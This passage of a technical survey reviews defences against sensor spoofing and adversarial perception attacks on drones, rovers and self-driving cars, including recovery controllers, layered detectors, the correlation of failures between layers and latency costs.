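In *Software-based Realtime Recovery from Sensor Attacks on Robotic Vehicles*, Choi, Kate and colleagues (2020) used predictions as backups for individual sensors. They fitted a model to each vehicle's behaviour to predict its next state from its current state and the commands it receives. A "software sensor" uses this prediction to calculate what each physical sensor should report. During an attack, the calculated readings replace only those from the compromised sensors. The researchers tested the method on six vehicles, including a real four-rotor drone and a rover, and reported that it prevented crashes even when they attacked several sensors. The method did much worse when other researchers tested it later.

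A year later, *PID-Piper* (Dash, Li and colleagues, 2021) replaced the controller instead. Its feed-forward controller, built with machine learning, runs alongside the usual one and monitors it. A feed-forward controller works mainly from the planned movement and doesn't keep reacting to measured errors, so false readings affect its commands less. Dash and Pattabiraman write that this controller takes over during an attack and completes the mission.

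On three real and three simulated vehicles, PID-Piper completed 83% of missions under attack without a crash, compared with 13% for software sensors. A mission counted as complete if the vehicle ended less than 10 metres from its destination. PID-Piper used about 7% more processor time. However, Pattabiraman (2022) acknowledged in a presentation that PID-Piper can't handle simultaneous attacks on several sensors, such as GPS and the gyroscope.

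### DeLorean

Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks*, addressed this problem with DeLorean, which appeared in its final form in 2024. It relies on an existing detector, PID-Piper's in the tests, and then identifies which sensors to replace:

1. During normal travel, the software records the vehicle's position, speed, orientation and other measurements in successive windows of 15 to 18.5 seconds.
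2. When the detector raises an alarm, the software discards the current window, which may contain false data, and keeps the previous one.
3. For each measurement, it compares two recent changes with a limit, δ. The researchers set δ to the median change in attack-free trips plus three standard deviations. If both changes exceed δ, the software treats the sensor as compromised.
4. Starting from the last trusted state, a model of the vehicle calculates forward to the present. The results replace the compromised sensors' readings, while the other sensors stay in use. This step is called state reconstruction.
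5. A special recovery controller steers the vehicle, starting from the reconstructed state.

The paper presents the third step as probabilistic reasoning on a factor graph, a diagram that links observed errors to possible causes. With the functions the paper gives, this reasoning amounts to the two comparisons with δ. Because those comparisons detect sudden changes, the diagnosis should have difficulty with slow drift. For GPS position, δ was about 3 to 6 metres between successive readings, and a careful spoofer needs to shift the position by far less than that each time.

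Earlier methods that used recorded states ignored every sensor after an alarm. In a test of one such method, a drone whose GPS and accelerometer were under attack rose to 18 metres instead of 10 because the controller had no current measurement of its height. It later landed 15 metres from its destination. In a similar flight with DeLorean, the drone stayed within 1.5 metres of its path during take-off and landed at its destination.

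The researchers tested DeLorean on three real drones, a real rover, and a simulated drone and rover. They added false values to the sensor readings in software, such as GPS errors of 5 to 50 metres, and assumed that there were no obstacles. The table shows the percentage of missions that the simulated vehicles completed, again to within 10 metres:

| Types of sensor attacked | Software sensors | PID-Piper | Ignoring all sensors | DeLorean |
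|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 84 | 100 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 84 | 100 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 82 | 88 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 82 | 82 |

Identifying the compromised sensors raised the success rate by up to 16 percentage points compared with ignoring every sensor. The benefit disappeared when the researchers attacked all five sensor types, because no genuine readings were left. With one type under attack, DeLorean lengthened missions by 2.4%, while ignoring every sensor lengthened them by 14.5%. The real vehicles completed about 92% of their missions and never crashed.

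Diagnosis can also prevent unnecessary recovery, because it is a second check on the alarm. In 20 simulated flights in wind with no attack, it wrongly identified a sensor as attacked in one flight (5%). Diagnosis based on the residuals of existing detectors did so in 15 to 20% of flights.

Dash and colleagues also tried three adaptive attacks on a simulated drone, each meant to put false data into DeLorean's recorded history. The detector caught a randomly varying error within one window. A gradually increasing error and an intermittent one both corrupted the history, but they moved the drone only 3.3 and 2.1 metres off its path, respectively, and DeLorean still recovered it. These are individual demonstrations and don't provide a success rate.

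### SpecGuard

A recovery method can prevent an immediate crash but still leave a drone in danger. In one test, the operator's rules required a drone to stay above 25 metres. When researchers attacked its gyroscope, an earlier recovery method kept it in the air, but at 15 metres, where it could have hit a building.

In *SpecGuard*, Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman (2024) trained a recovery controller to follow such rules during an attack. Adversarial training is central to SpecGuard's design, although the survey by Lopez Pellicer and colleagues mentions no robust training in it. SpecGuard also uses PID-Piper's detector and DeLorean's diagnosis and state reconstruction.

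**Turning rules into rewards.** The researchers took 12 rules from the PX4 and ArduPilot autopilots. These include staying at least 5 metres from obstacles, within 10 metres of the planned path and inside the permitted area. They wrote the rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions that must hold always or at some point within a set time. They then gave each rule a reward. For staying within a distance a of the path, it is

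$$\rho = \frac{1}{1+e^{k(d-a)}} \;\text{ if } d<a, \qquad \rho = 0 \;\text{ if } d>a$$

where d is the drone's distance from the path and k sets how steeply the reward falls. With a = 10 metres and k = 1, the reward is 0.88 at 8 metres and 0.62 at 9.5 metres. The policy therefore learns to turn back before it breaks the rule. With simple rewards of 1 for obeying a rule and 0 for breaking it, about 25% of the tests ended in violations even without an attack. With graded rewards, there were none in 500 missions.

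After the policy has learned the rules, a second network, the attack agent, learns to disrupt it. The agent chooses which sensor to attack, how large the false values are and how long they last. The two networks train in turn, with the policy learning to reduce the disruption to the mission and the agent learning to increase it.

The range of possible attacks makes this difficult. False GPS signals alone can shift each of the drone's three position coordinates by up to 50 metres in either direction, and the policy would have to learn to respond during take-off, turns and landing. It would also have to learn to handle attacks on every other sensor.

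The policy receives the reconstructed state, so it only has to handle the errors that remain after reconstruction. If these are at most 2 metres instead of 50, the range of errors is 25 times smaller for each coordinate and more than 15,000 times smaller for all three together. In ten simulated missions, reconstruction had an average squared position error of 3.25, compared with 18.91 for the autopilot's ordinary sensor fusion and 10.33 for a network that filters out false data.

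One version of SpecGuard always controls the vehicle, and another takes over only after an alarm. The second version trained in about 5 hours instead of 20 and brought vehicles back into compliance three times faster. It also broke slightly fewer rules under attack, so the remaining tests used it.

The main tests used a simulated drone and rover in ten environments, including city streets, parks and a factory. The researchers attacked one of six types of sensor at a time, either with obvious false readings or with small ones designed to avoid detection. They counted a recovery as successful if the vehicle got within 5 metres of its final destination without crashing or stalling.

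SpecGuard recovered the vehicle in 92.1% of missions with obvious attacks and 90.4% with stealthy ones. The five earlier methods recovered 37.5 to 46% under obvious attacks and 17 to 43% under stealthy ones. Even when SpecGuard failed, there were no collisions. In two examples, the vehicle was still under attack as it approached a destination surrounded by obstacles, and it stopped 7 or 8 metres short to keep a safe distance from them.

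The researchers also flew a real drone and drove a real rover on 20 missions each, adding the false readings in software as they had in the simulations. The drone recovered in 90% of its missions and the rover in all of them. SpecGuard increased processor time by 15.3% on the drone and 13.7% on the rover, about twice the increase from DeLorean.

DeLorean recovered only about 46% of vehicles under obvious attacks in this comparison, although it had completed every mission in its own tests when one sensor type was compromised. The new missions were harder, with obstacles and a limit of 5 metres instead of 10. The comparison may also underestimate DeLorean by leaving out the special recovery controller used in DeLorean's own paper. The SpecGuard paper describes DeLorean as returning control to the vehicle's original controller.

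For the ablation, the researchers removed two main components, one at a time, and ran 1,200 simulated missions with each reduced version. The violation rate is the share of an attack's intended rule violations that occurred.

| Version | Violation rate | Missions recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Complete SpecGuard | 13.5% | 92.1% |
| State reconstruction with the original controller | 60.4% | 45.8% |
| Adversarially trained policy without state reconstruction | 67.9% | About half as many as the complete version |

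This is strong evidence that the two components work better together than separately. Reconstruction alone leaves errors that the original controller handles badly, while the policy alone has to learn from too wide a range of attacks. But the ablation doesn't measure what adversarial training contributes, and much of the improvement could come from the rules. To separate the two, Dash and colleagues would have needed to test reconstruction with a policy trained only to follow the rules, which they did not do.

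The evaluation also did not include an attack designed against the finished policy. The threat model allows an attacker who knows the vehicle's hardware and software, and the attack agent adapted to the policy during training. In the evaluation, however, the false readings were either constant or changed gradually. The stealthy attacks took the detector into account but, unlike Panda's attacks on a navigation policy, were not optimised to exploit the policy's mistakes. The 92% recovery rate could therefore be much lower against an adaptive attacker.

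Attacking two sensors at once also made SpecGuard less effective. In 600 simulated missions with false GPS and gyroscope readings, it failed to prevent violations in 24% of cases, almost twice the rate for attacks on one sensor. The researchers consider such attacks difficult to carry out against a moving vehicle.

### ARMOR

DeLorean and the final version of SpecGuard respond only after an alarm, so they can't counter an attack the detector hasn't caught yet. *ARMOR* (Dash, Chan and colleagues, 2025) introduced a drone controller that is trained in two stages and works continuously without a separate detector.

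In the first stage, a network called the teacher encoder receives the drone's sensor data along with information that only a simulator can provide, including which sensor is under attack, how large the false values are and how long the attack lasts. It summarises these inputs as 20 average values and their uncertainties. A policy learns to fly the drone from this summary through reinforcement learning.

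In the second stage, a student encoder learns to produce nearly the same summary from the last 200 time steps of sensor data alone. Its training minimises

$$\|l-\bar{l}\|^2 + \|a(l)-a(\bar{l})\|^2 + L_{\text{attack}}$$

where l is the student's summary, l̄ is the teacher's, and a is the action the policy takes in response. The last term penalises the student for misidentifying the type of attack. In flight, the drone uses only the student and the policy. The student can recognise a slow drift because it sees how the readings develop over time.

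The researchers compared ARMOR with RARL, a form of adversarial training in which a second policy learns to disrupt the first, and with HRP, which switches between a learned controller and a PID controller. They tested all three on one simulated four-rotor drone with attacks on five types of sensor. The table shows the percentage of missions that ended within 5 metres of the destination:

| Attack | HRP | RARL | ARMOR |
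|---|---|---|---|
| GPS | 40 | 82 | 87 |
| Gyroscope | 32 | 78 | 83 |
| Stealthy GPS attacks | 58.5 | 63.2 | 80.7 |
| Gyroscope, after training on GPS attacks only | – | 0 | 60 |
| GPS, after training on gyroscope attacks only | – | 5 | 70 |
| GPS and accelerometer, after training on gyroscope attacks only | – | 5 | 55 |

Across all five types of sensor, ARMOR succeeded in 88% of missions and RARL in 83%, and neither crashed. ARMOR's advantage was much larger for stealthy attacks and for attacks absent from training. RARL crashed in 18% of the stealthy attacks and ARMOR in none. When unfamiliar attacks targeted both GPS and the accelerometer, ARMOR crashed in 8% of missions and RARL in 80%.

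ARMOR therefore depends less than adversarial training does on the attacks in the training data, but it still fails 30 to 50% of the time against new attacks. Dash and colleagues did not compare it with SpecGuard, test it on a real drone or design an attack to mislead the student encoder. If the encoder's output is wrong, no separate check corrects it. The same laboratory at the University of British Columbia developed PID-Piper, DeLorean, SpecGuard and ARMOR, and its researchers also ran the comparisons with earlier methods.

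### A fallback module in a small car

Tsai, Abrar and Hariri (2026) describe a similar design for cars in *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles*. If a detector finds a fault in a main software module, a trusted backup module takes over and the car keeps driving. They tested parts of this design on the QCar, a small research vehicle with cameras, LiDAR and a depth camera.

In one experiment, the researchers shone a laser into the depth camera to blind it and trained several models to recognise the resulting data. The best model identified 89% of the attacked samples and had an accuracy of 84%. Its false alarm rate, calculated from the published figures, was about 22%. The researchers also report a false alarm rate of 4% with no missed attacks at a suitable threshold, but only for one test portion in which almost four fifths of the samples came from attacks, compared with about half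 in the whole dataset.

The other experiment tested the backup with a different kind of attack, in which the researchers altered the object detector's files on the car's computer. Software on the car regularly calculated a cryptographic hash of these files, a short code that changes if anything in them changes. When the hash no longer matched the stored value, the car switched to the backup module and restored the original files.

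This check found every alteration. In the run the paper describes in detail, it took 0.03 seconds to detect the change and another 0.002 seconds to restore the files. Detection will usually take longer, because the check ran only once every one, three or five seconds. In another run, the car was travelling at about 0.33 metres per second and still stopped at a stop sign ten seconds after the attack.

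The alarm for the blinded camera did not trigger the backup in either experiment, so the results don't show that the complete design can withstand an attack on a sensor. A hash can reveal altered files but not a blinded camera. Switching to another object detector wouldn't help much if it used the same camera. The threat model for the driverless taxi also assumes the attacker can't reach its onboard software, so the successful part of the test involved an attacker that the model excludes.

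### Emergency braking with false LiDAR objects

Many cars have safety controllers as a last layer of protection. Automatic emergency braking acts when a collision is imminent, and adaptive cruise control keeps a safe distance from the car ahead. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl, 2025) tests whether these controllers still help when the perception software they share with the rest of the car gives them false information.

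The braking controller calculates the time to collision, which is the distance to the nearest obstacle divided by the closing speed, and brakes when it falls below 1.2 seconds. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, this happens 12 metres from the obstacle. Braking at 6 metres per second squared takes 8.3 metres, so the car stops in time. If the controller reacts 0.6 seconds late, the car has only 6 metres left and hits the obstacle.

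The researchers ran closed-loop tests in a simulator, where they changed the output of the LiDAR object detector instead of imitating laser pulses or adversarial objects. They removed real vehicles, added false ones, changed distances and made objects flicker in and out of view. Without these changes, there were no collisions in 720 runs.

Missing objects caused the most harm. On a motorway, when the vehicle ahead disappeared from the data for more than 0.4 seconds, 27.3% of runs ended in a collision. When the vehicle reappeared, the controller treated it as a new object and braked an average of 0.6 seconds late. False obstacles, most of which lasted less than 0.3 seconds, caused emergency braking in 41.8% of motorway runs. When objects flickered, the car alternately braked and accelerated in 52.4% of runs.

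The researchers then added three safeguards to the controllers without changing the perception software:

- **Waiting for confirmation.** The car made an emergency stop only if an obstacle appeared in at least three frames in a row. This reduced false braking by 63.7%.
- **Smoother braking.** A limit on how quickly the braking force could change stopped the alternation in 78.5% of the affected runs.
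- **Slowing down.** The car reduced its speed when the list of objects became unstable. Collisions caused by missing vehicles fell from 27.3% to 9.4% on the motorway, while journeys took 6.8% longer.

Together, the safeguards reduced collisions by 68.9% and false emergency braking by 54.1%. Confirmation alone reduced false braking by more, 63.7%, so the safeguards may interfere with one another, or the two figures may cover different sets of runs.

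A last layer that uses the same perception as the others can therefore still help, but only when the attack causes instability in the data that the layer can respond to. An attacker who keeps a false vehicle in view for four frames can get past the confirmation rule, and one who hides a real vehicle throughout the approach can prevent the braking controller from responding to it. Ganiuly and colleagues did not test attacks adapted to the safeguards, and they acknowledge that the safeguards cannot fully compensate when real objects stay hidden for a long time. A radar connected directly to the brakes could still detect a vehicle missing from the LiDAR data, but their controllers received only LiDAR objects and data on the car's own movement.

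## Arranging the layers, and why they can fail together

The protection an extra layer adds to a combined defence depends on how the designers connect it to the other layers and on whether one attack can defeat them all. For example, a braking controller that gets its list of obstacles from the same LiDAR software as the rest of the car tends to fail when that software fails.

### Series, parallel and selective arrangements

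When layers run in series, each one works on the output of the one before. A purifier might clean the camera image before a robustly trained object detector runs on it. Each layer can simplify the next one's task. In SpecGuard, for example, the policy only has to handle the errors that remain after state reconstruction. But the delays add up, and an early mistake affects every later layer.

In a parallel arrangement, the layers work at the same time and the software compares their outputs. The delay is that of the slowest layer, provided the computer can run them all at once. Designers need a rule for disagreements, such as raising an alarm if any layer detects a problem, or requiring a minimum number of sensors to agree, as interval fusion does.

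A selector runs a few lightweight checks all the time and turns on other defences when conditions change. This saves computation and limits side effects. If purification lowers accuracy on clean images by 16 percentage points, but the selector wrongly activates it for 1% of them, the average loss is 0.16 points. However, if the selector recognises 90% of attacks and activates a defence that stops 90% of those, 19% of all attacks get through. An attacker can also target the selector, either by staying below its threshold or by provoking a switch to a mode that is easier to attack.

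### GuardAI

GuardAI, an EU-funded project with ten partners that runs from October 2024 to September 2027, plans to use all three arrangements. It covers drones that monitor infrastructure, connected cars and 5G networks. *Report on adversarial, context-aware and anomaly detection techniques* (Pikoulis, Mavrokefalidis and Lalos, 2026) outlines the design. A purifier first cleans the camera image. Colour and infrared cameras then work in parallel, while another check compares object detection with segmentation, which labels every pixel by what it shows. Checks on three-dimensional data start only when such data is available and earlier confidence levels warrant them.

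*Enhancing Resilience, Efficiency, and Trustworthiness of Edge AI in Safety-Critical Systems (GuardAI)* (Savva, Demirel and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate recommender that will choose defences for each situation. It will draw on a database of attacks, matching defences, and each application's limits on delay and energy. The project plans to simulate attacks, rank the defences by how well they work within those limits, and train the recommender on the results.

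By early 2026, the partners had tested many parts separately but not the whole system. GuardAI's news page (2026) reports only "first steps" towards joining the main components at a meeting in November 2025.

| Part | Measured | Planned |
|---|---|---|
| Purifier | Accuracy of 63% instead of 0% on aerial photographs under projected gradient descent | Purification in a single step |
| Infrared fallback | Average precision of 28.4 instead of 20.3 under image noise | Detecting an attack before switching |
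| Comparison of object detection and segmentation | Agreement drops under attack (no figures given) | Tests with adaptive attacks |
| Matching camera views to satellite images | GPS errors of 10 metres cut by half in a road dataset | Purifying the images before matching |
| Recommender | – | Building and training it |
| Whole system | – | Tests with drones and a self-driving test car |

The purifier is a faster version of the diffusion method and is unrelated to Han and colleagues' detector, which is also called VisionGuard. On aerial photographs with no attack, it reduced accuracy from 87.1% to 70.9%, so the share of wrong answers more than doubled. On a small computer of the kind a drone might carry, a compressed version took 3.1 seconds per high-resolution image, compared with 214 seconds for the standard method. This is still slow, because a drone flying at 10 metres per second would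 travel 31 metres in 3.1 seconds. In the planned design, the later layers also have to wait for the purifier.

The purifier kept 78.4% accuracy on face photographs against an attack that estimates gradients through the purification process, compared with 55.7% for the standard method. Pikoulis and colleagues explain that their process contains no randomness and hides the gradients the attack needs. This makes the result less reassuring, because another attack might find usable gradients. Because the process has no randomness and can take as few as 30 steps, an attacker might even be able to calculate the gradients exactly.

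The infrared result is also weaker than it looks. Under noise, the infrared camera alone scored 27.5, so adding the colour camera gained less than one point. Precision, the share of reported boxes that are correct, fell from 66% for infrared alone to 52% for the combination, because the software keeps boxes that only one camera supports. Savva and colleagues report a similar gain under noise, from 16.2 with the colour camera alone to 20.9 with both cameras, but they don't compare the combination with infrared alone.

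### How often two layers fail together

Suppose two layers each miss 10% of attacks, and the system raises an alarm if either layer does. An attack then succeeds only if both miss it. The probability of this is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

where p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses. If the failures are independent, ρ is 0 and the layers jointly miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If ρ is 0.5, they miss 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%. If ρ is 1, they miss the same 10% of attacks and the second layer adds nothing.

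The same formula applies to false alarms. If each layer has a false alarm rate of 1% and the errors are independent, at least one layer raises a false alarm on 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%, of normal inputs. Requiring both layers to agree almost eliminates false alarms but misses more attacks than a single layer would:

| Alarm rule | Correlation of errors | Attacks missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
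| One layer alone | – | 10% | 1% |
| Either of two | 0 | 1% | 1.99% |
| Either of two | 0.5 | 5.5% | 1.5% |
| Both of two | 0 | 19% | 0.01% |
| Both of two | 0.5 | 14.5% | 0.5% |
| At least two of three | 0 | 2.8% | 0.03% |

With three independent layers, a majority rule reduces both missed attacks and false alarms. Lowering a single layer's threshold also reduces missed attacks but causes more false alarms, so a fair comparison sets the single layer and the combination to the same false alarm rate.

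Additional layers help very little if some attacks defeat all of them for a common reason. Suppose 5% of attacks defeat every layer, and each layer's other misses are independent. If each layer misses 10% of attacks in total, two layers together miss 5.3% and three miss 5.01%. If all misses were independent, three layers would miss only 0.1%.

### Attackers who search for a joint failure

These probabilities describe a fixed set of attacks, such as the ones in a test. An attacker who knows the defence can instead search for an input that defeats every layer. If one in 100 candidate attacks does so, an attacker who tries 500 independent candidates on a copy of the system has a 99% chance of finding one, and can then use it repeatedly. Using gradients usually makes the search much faster. Security against such an attacker therefore depends on whether an input that defeats every layer exists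 within the attacker's means and how hard it is to find, which the joint miss rate from an ordinary test doesn't measure.

In GuardAI's experiments, Pikoulis and colleagues searched for a patch that would fool the colour and infrared cameras together. Their software repeatedly varied the patches and scored each by its success against whichever camera it fooled less, so a patch could score well only by fooling both. The resulting patch suppressed detections in both cameras and in the combined output, although it affected infrared less.

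Layers that share model features can share weaknesses. Object detection and segmentation often use the same backbone, the part of a network that extracts features from the image. An attacker who alters those features might make both tasks give the same wrong answer. Each attack in GuardAI's tests targeted only one of the two tasks, which makes their outputs more likely to disagree. Pikoulis and colleagues say the most critical next step is to test against attackers who keep the outputs in agreement.

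Layers can also depend on the same data in less obvious ways. GuardAI's satellite matching is meant to correct false GPS positions, but the software may use the GPS position to choose which satellite image to load. If a spoofer has moved the reported position by a kilometre, the software compares the camera's view with an image of the wrong place. A poor match might reveal the attack, but it wouldn't show where the vehicle is.

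### Ensembles of weak defences

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested whether several weak defences make a strong one. They attacked three combinations with full knowledge of the models and defences:

- **Feature squeezing** makes simplified copies of an image, one with fewer colour levels and one with smoothed pixels. It raises an alarm if the classifier's answers for the original and the copies differ too much.
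- **Specialists+1** combines one general classifier with many specialists, each trained on only some of the classes. Disagreement among them suggests an attack.
- **Three detectors** from unrelated research projects examine the same image, and any of them can raise the alarm.

The attacker searched for the smallest change that would produce a wrong answer without an alarm. For the three detectors, He and colleagues combined the scores into one:

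$$D(x) = \max\{D_1(x),\,D_2(x),\,D_3(x)\}$$

A positive score triggers an alarm, so an image with D(x) below zero passes all three. They then built a single classifier that outputs the label "adversarial" whenever D(x) is positive. This let them use a standard attack, with the added requirement that it avoid that label.

The attacks succeeded on every image in the tests of feature squeezing and specialists+1, and He and colleagues also defeated the three detectors. The table shows the average distortion they needed, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with pixel values from 0 to 1:

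| Combination | Images | No defence | Strongest part alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | Handwritten digits | 1.38 | 3.86 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing | Small colour photographs | 0.214 | 0.945 | 0.601 |
| Specialists+1 | Handwritten digits | 1.38 | – | 2.50 |
| Three detectors | Small colour photographs | 0.11 | – | 0.18 |

For photographs, the combined version of feature squeezing took less distortion to defeat than colour reduction alone. An image that fools the combination should generally fool colour reduction too, so the search against colour reduction alone probably missed less distorted images that would have worked. If so, the figure of 0.945 overstates the strength of colour reduction.

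A distortion of 0.601 is tiny, since it typically changes each colour value by about 3 of 255 levels. He et al. also call the distortions for digits small, but a distortion of 4.76 typically changes each pixel by 17% of its range. Combining defences made attacks on digits noticeably harder but did not stop them.

To find out why the three detectors added so little to one another, the researchers designed images to fool one detector and tried them on the others. Images designed to fool a detector by Gong and colleagues also fooled one by Feinman and colleagues 96% of the time, and images designed to fool a detector by Metzen and colleagues did so 92% of the time. Feinman's detector therefore added almost nothing to the other two. Images that fooled Feinman's detector fooled the others only about 20% of the time. An attacker who optimises against all three at once doesn't need images made for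 one detector to happen to fool the others.

Other evidence from that period suggests that detectors are easy to evade. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detectors and found that features thought to be typical of adversarial examples were not inherent to them.

*ATHENA* (2020) argues for combining many weak defences. It trains many classifiers, each on images transformed in a different way, and combines their answers, for example by majority vote. No set of two or three transformations worked against every attack, but a larger and more varied set could make up for the weaknesses of its members. This is a reasonable argument against judging all combinations by small ones. Still, all of ATHENA's classifiers work from the same image, so an attacker can optimise one altered image against the whole group.

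The tests by He and colleagues are also limited evidence about vehicles. The images were at most 32 pixels wide, the attacker could change any pixel directly, and every layer examined the same image. The results are strong evidence against stacking weak image checks, but they don't cover a layer that measures something other than the image.

### Detecting an attack is nearly as hard as resisting it

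Detecting a manipulated image is closer in difficulty to classifying it correctly than designers often assume when they add a detector. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that if a detector is robust to changes up to size ε, one can construct a classifier that is equally robust to changes up to ε/2.

The proof assumes a system that either labels an image or rejects it as suspicious. For a given clean image x, the system must label x correctly. For every altered image within distance ε of x, it must either give the correct label or reject the image. The new classifier handles an image x̂, altered by at most ε/2, as follows:

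1. It runs the original system on x̂ and keeps the label if there is one.
2. If the system rejects x̂, it searches all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the system accepts.
3. It outputs the label of that image.

The search always finds an image that the system accepts, because x itself is accepted and lies within ε/2 of x̂. Any image it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε away from x, so the system must label it correctly. Tramèr also proved a converse, that a classifier robust to changes of ε/2 yields a detector robust to changes of ε.

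However, the search in the second step is practically impossible for a neural network because there are too many images to check. The theorem therefore doesn't provide a usable classifier, and it doesn't rule out a fast detector for a problem that no fast classifier can solve. Tramèr argues that the result is still informative because the construction needs no extra training data and a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power.

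Designers can therefore check claims about a detector by halving the size of the changes it supposedly withstands and comparing its success rate with that of the best robust classifiers at the smaller size. One detector's published results implied a classifier with 75% accuracy at a size where the best known classifier reached 30%. Of the 14 detectors Tramèr examined, 12 implied classifiers far better than any known at the time, mostly because their developers hadn't tested them against adaptive attacks. Certified defences matched the theorem closely. A certified classifier reached 39% for changes up to 4/255, and a certified detector reached 37% for changes up to 8/255.

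The proof requires a measure of distance in which two steps of ε/2 never add up to more than ε. The usual definition of an adversarial patch, a single altered area of limited size, doesn't meet this requirement. For example, altering one patch in the left corner of an image and then another in the right corner leaves two separate patches, which the definition doesn't allow. The theorem therefore doesn't cover patches, the main threat to a car's cameras.

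The theorem also compares a detector and a classifier that use the same information, so if the detector uses both camera and radar data, the classifier in the proof does too. The theorem therefore doesn't show how much the radar can contribute.

Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) follow up on this work in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, using definitions from cryptography. They find that detecting attacks and mitigating them are equivalent problems for classification. A later version of the paper, *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (2025), considers an attacker and a defender with a quadratic gap in computing power. Under that condition, every learnable classification task has either a defence, or an attack that fools all defenders of a certain class. A car's perception tasks could fall into either category.

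### Layers that rely on different physics

The best argument for combined defences is that layers based on different physical measurements can make conflicting demands on an attacker. Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second is 45 metres behind a van moving at 5 metres per second. A patch on the van makes the object detector draw a box of constant size, so the van seems to be keeping pace with the car and the planner doesn't brake.

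The radar measures the closing speed directly, from the change in frequency of the reflected signal, and reports 15 metres per second. To prevent braking, the attacker needs the box to imply a closing speed of zero, but to match the radar it must grow by half within a second, as the distance shrinks to 30 metres. No patch can make it do both, so the attacker would need a second device that falsifies the radar signal in step with the patch. Vehicle dynamics add another constraint, because a van can't accelerate from 5 to 20 metres per second between two camera frames.

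This argument depends on several conditions:

- **The attacker can't control all the measurements.** A single object that misleads camera, LiDAR and radar removes the conflict, as does a radar spoofer working in step with a patch. GuardAI's patch shows that even colour and infrared cameras may not be different enough.
- **The checks don't depend on the same data.** This condition fails if the camera's boxes determine which radar points the software keeps, as in some of the models that Zhou and colleagues studied.
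- **The tolerances are narrow.** If the software accepts a difference of 3 metres per second between the camera and the radar, an attacker can falsify the closing speed by that much. After two seconds, the resulting distance error is 6 metres.
- **The vehicle responds safely to a disagreement.** If the planner ignores the radar's objection, the conflict doesn't help. If it brakes hard at every disagreement, an attacker who wants a needless stop only has to create one.

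PercepGuard's success against adaptive attacks provides some support. However, the label and movement it compares both come from the camera, so the result doesn't measure how much a physically different sensor would add.

### Layers that weaken one another

A layer can also remove information that another layer needs. If a purifier smooths away the fine pattern that a patch detector looks for, the detector may miss the attack even though the purified image still causes errors in the object detector. GuardAI plans to put its purifier first, and in the test on aerial photographs the classifier still misclassified 37% of the attacked images after purification. A detector placed after the purifier would have to catch those errors with fewer traces of the attack.

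Giving the detector the original image avoids this problem. The system can also classify both the original and the purified image and treat a difference between the answers as a warning. Feature squeezing uses the same principle, but He and colleagues defeated it by finding images whose original and squeezed versions all produced similar wrong answers.

A purifier's errors can also cause false alarms. If it blurs a distant car in a clean image, object detection and segmentation may disagree, and the consistency check then reports an attack. Designers therefore have to set the check's threshold using purified images, and a higher threshold lets attackers cause more disagreement without being detected.

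Robust training can similarly lose some of its effect if the model trained only on unpurified images, because the purifier's output is unfamiliar to it. Fitting several layers onto a small computer may also require compressing the model. Savva and colleagues cite earlier findings that adversarial training becomes much less effective when developers store a model's weights as 8-bit integers instead of 32-bit numbers.

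## What integration costs

A defence against rare attacks also affects ordinary driving. It can delay the car's reactions, use battery charge, hide real objects or stop the car for no reason. Developers also have to recheck it after every change to the models around it.

### Time

At 25 metres per second (90 km/h), a car covers a metre every 40 milliseconds. If a defence layer adds 40 milliseconds between the camera and the brakes, the car gets a metre closer to an obstacle before it reacts, whether or not anyone is attacking it.

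He and Shi (2025), in *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems*, timed a full-size self-driving car running Autoware, an open-source driving system. It took an average of 522 milliseconds to turn sensor data into a driving decision, not counting the sensors' own recording time or the response of the brakes. The budget below starts with their measurements and adds an illustrative combined defence:

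| Stage | Time (ms) | Distance at 25 m/s (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing sensor data | 91 | 2.3 |
| Localisation | 31 | 0.8 |
| Perception | 281 | 7.0 |
| Planning | 119 | 3.0 |
| Adversarially trained object detector | +0 | 0 |
| Motion check, in parallel with perception | +0 | 0 |
| Patch removal before object detection | +69 | 1.7 |
| Waiting for two more frames to confirm an obstacle | +100 | 2.5 |
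| **Total** | **691** | **17.3** |

The figure for patch removal comes from *AdROD*, in which Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that running Segment and Complete with an object detector takes 5.6 times as long as running the object detector alone. Their object detector needs about 15 milliseconds per image on a Jetson AGX Xavier, an embedded computer for robots and vehicles, so patch removal would add 69 milliseconds if the same ratio holds there. The car He and Shi used had a much larger computer, so designers would need to repeat all these measurements on their own hardware.

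The defence adds 4.2 metres to the distance the car travels before braking. A car that would otherwise stop just short of an obstacle, braking at 6 metres per second squared, would instead hit it at about 7 metres per second (26 km/h).

The average decision took He and Shi's car 522 milliseconds, but one in a hundred took more than 1,037 milliseconds, long enough to travel 26 metres at this speed. Passing data between programs took 369 milliseconds of the average. He and Shi estimate that sharing memory between the programs would reduce the average to 290 milliseconds, although they implemented this only for localisation. If they are right, faster data transfer would save more time than the whole illustrative defence adds.

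The published running time of a defence usually leaves out such transfers. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports the same problem with large end-to-end driving models and concludes that a model's computing time can rule it out but can't show that it is fast enough. With the steps before and after the model included, one candidate missed a 1.2-second deadline by 4 milliseconds, and another typically took 1.5 seconds. *Trailblazer-F* (2026) reports average times of 1.7 and 5.1 seconds for two other models on a car's Jetson AGX Orin. Its method reduced these to 0.9 and 3.7 seconds. A car that runs such a model has hardly any time left for a purifier.

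### Which defences can run in parallel

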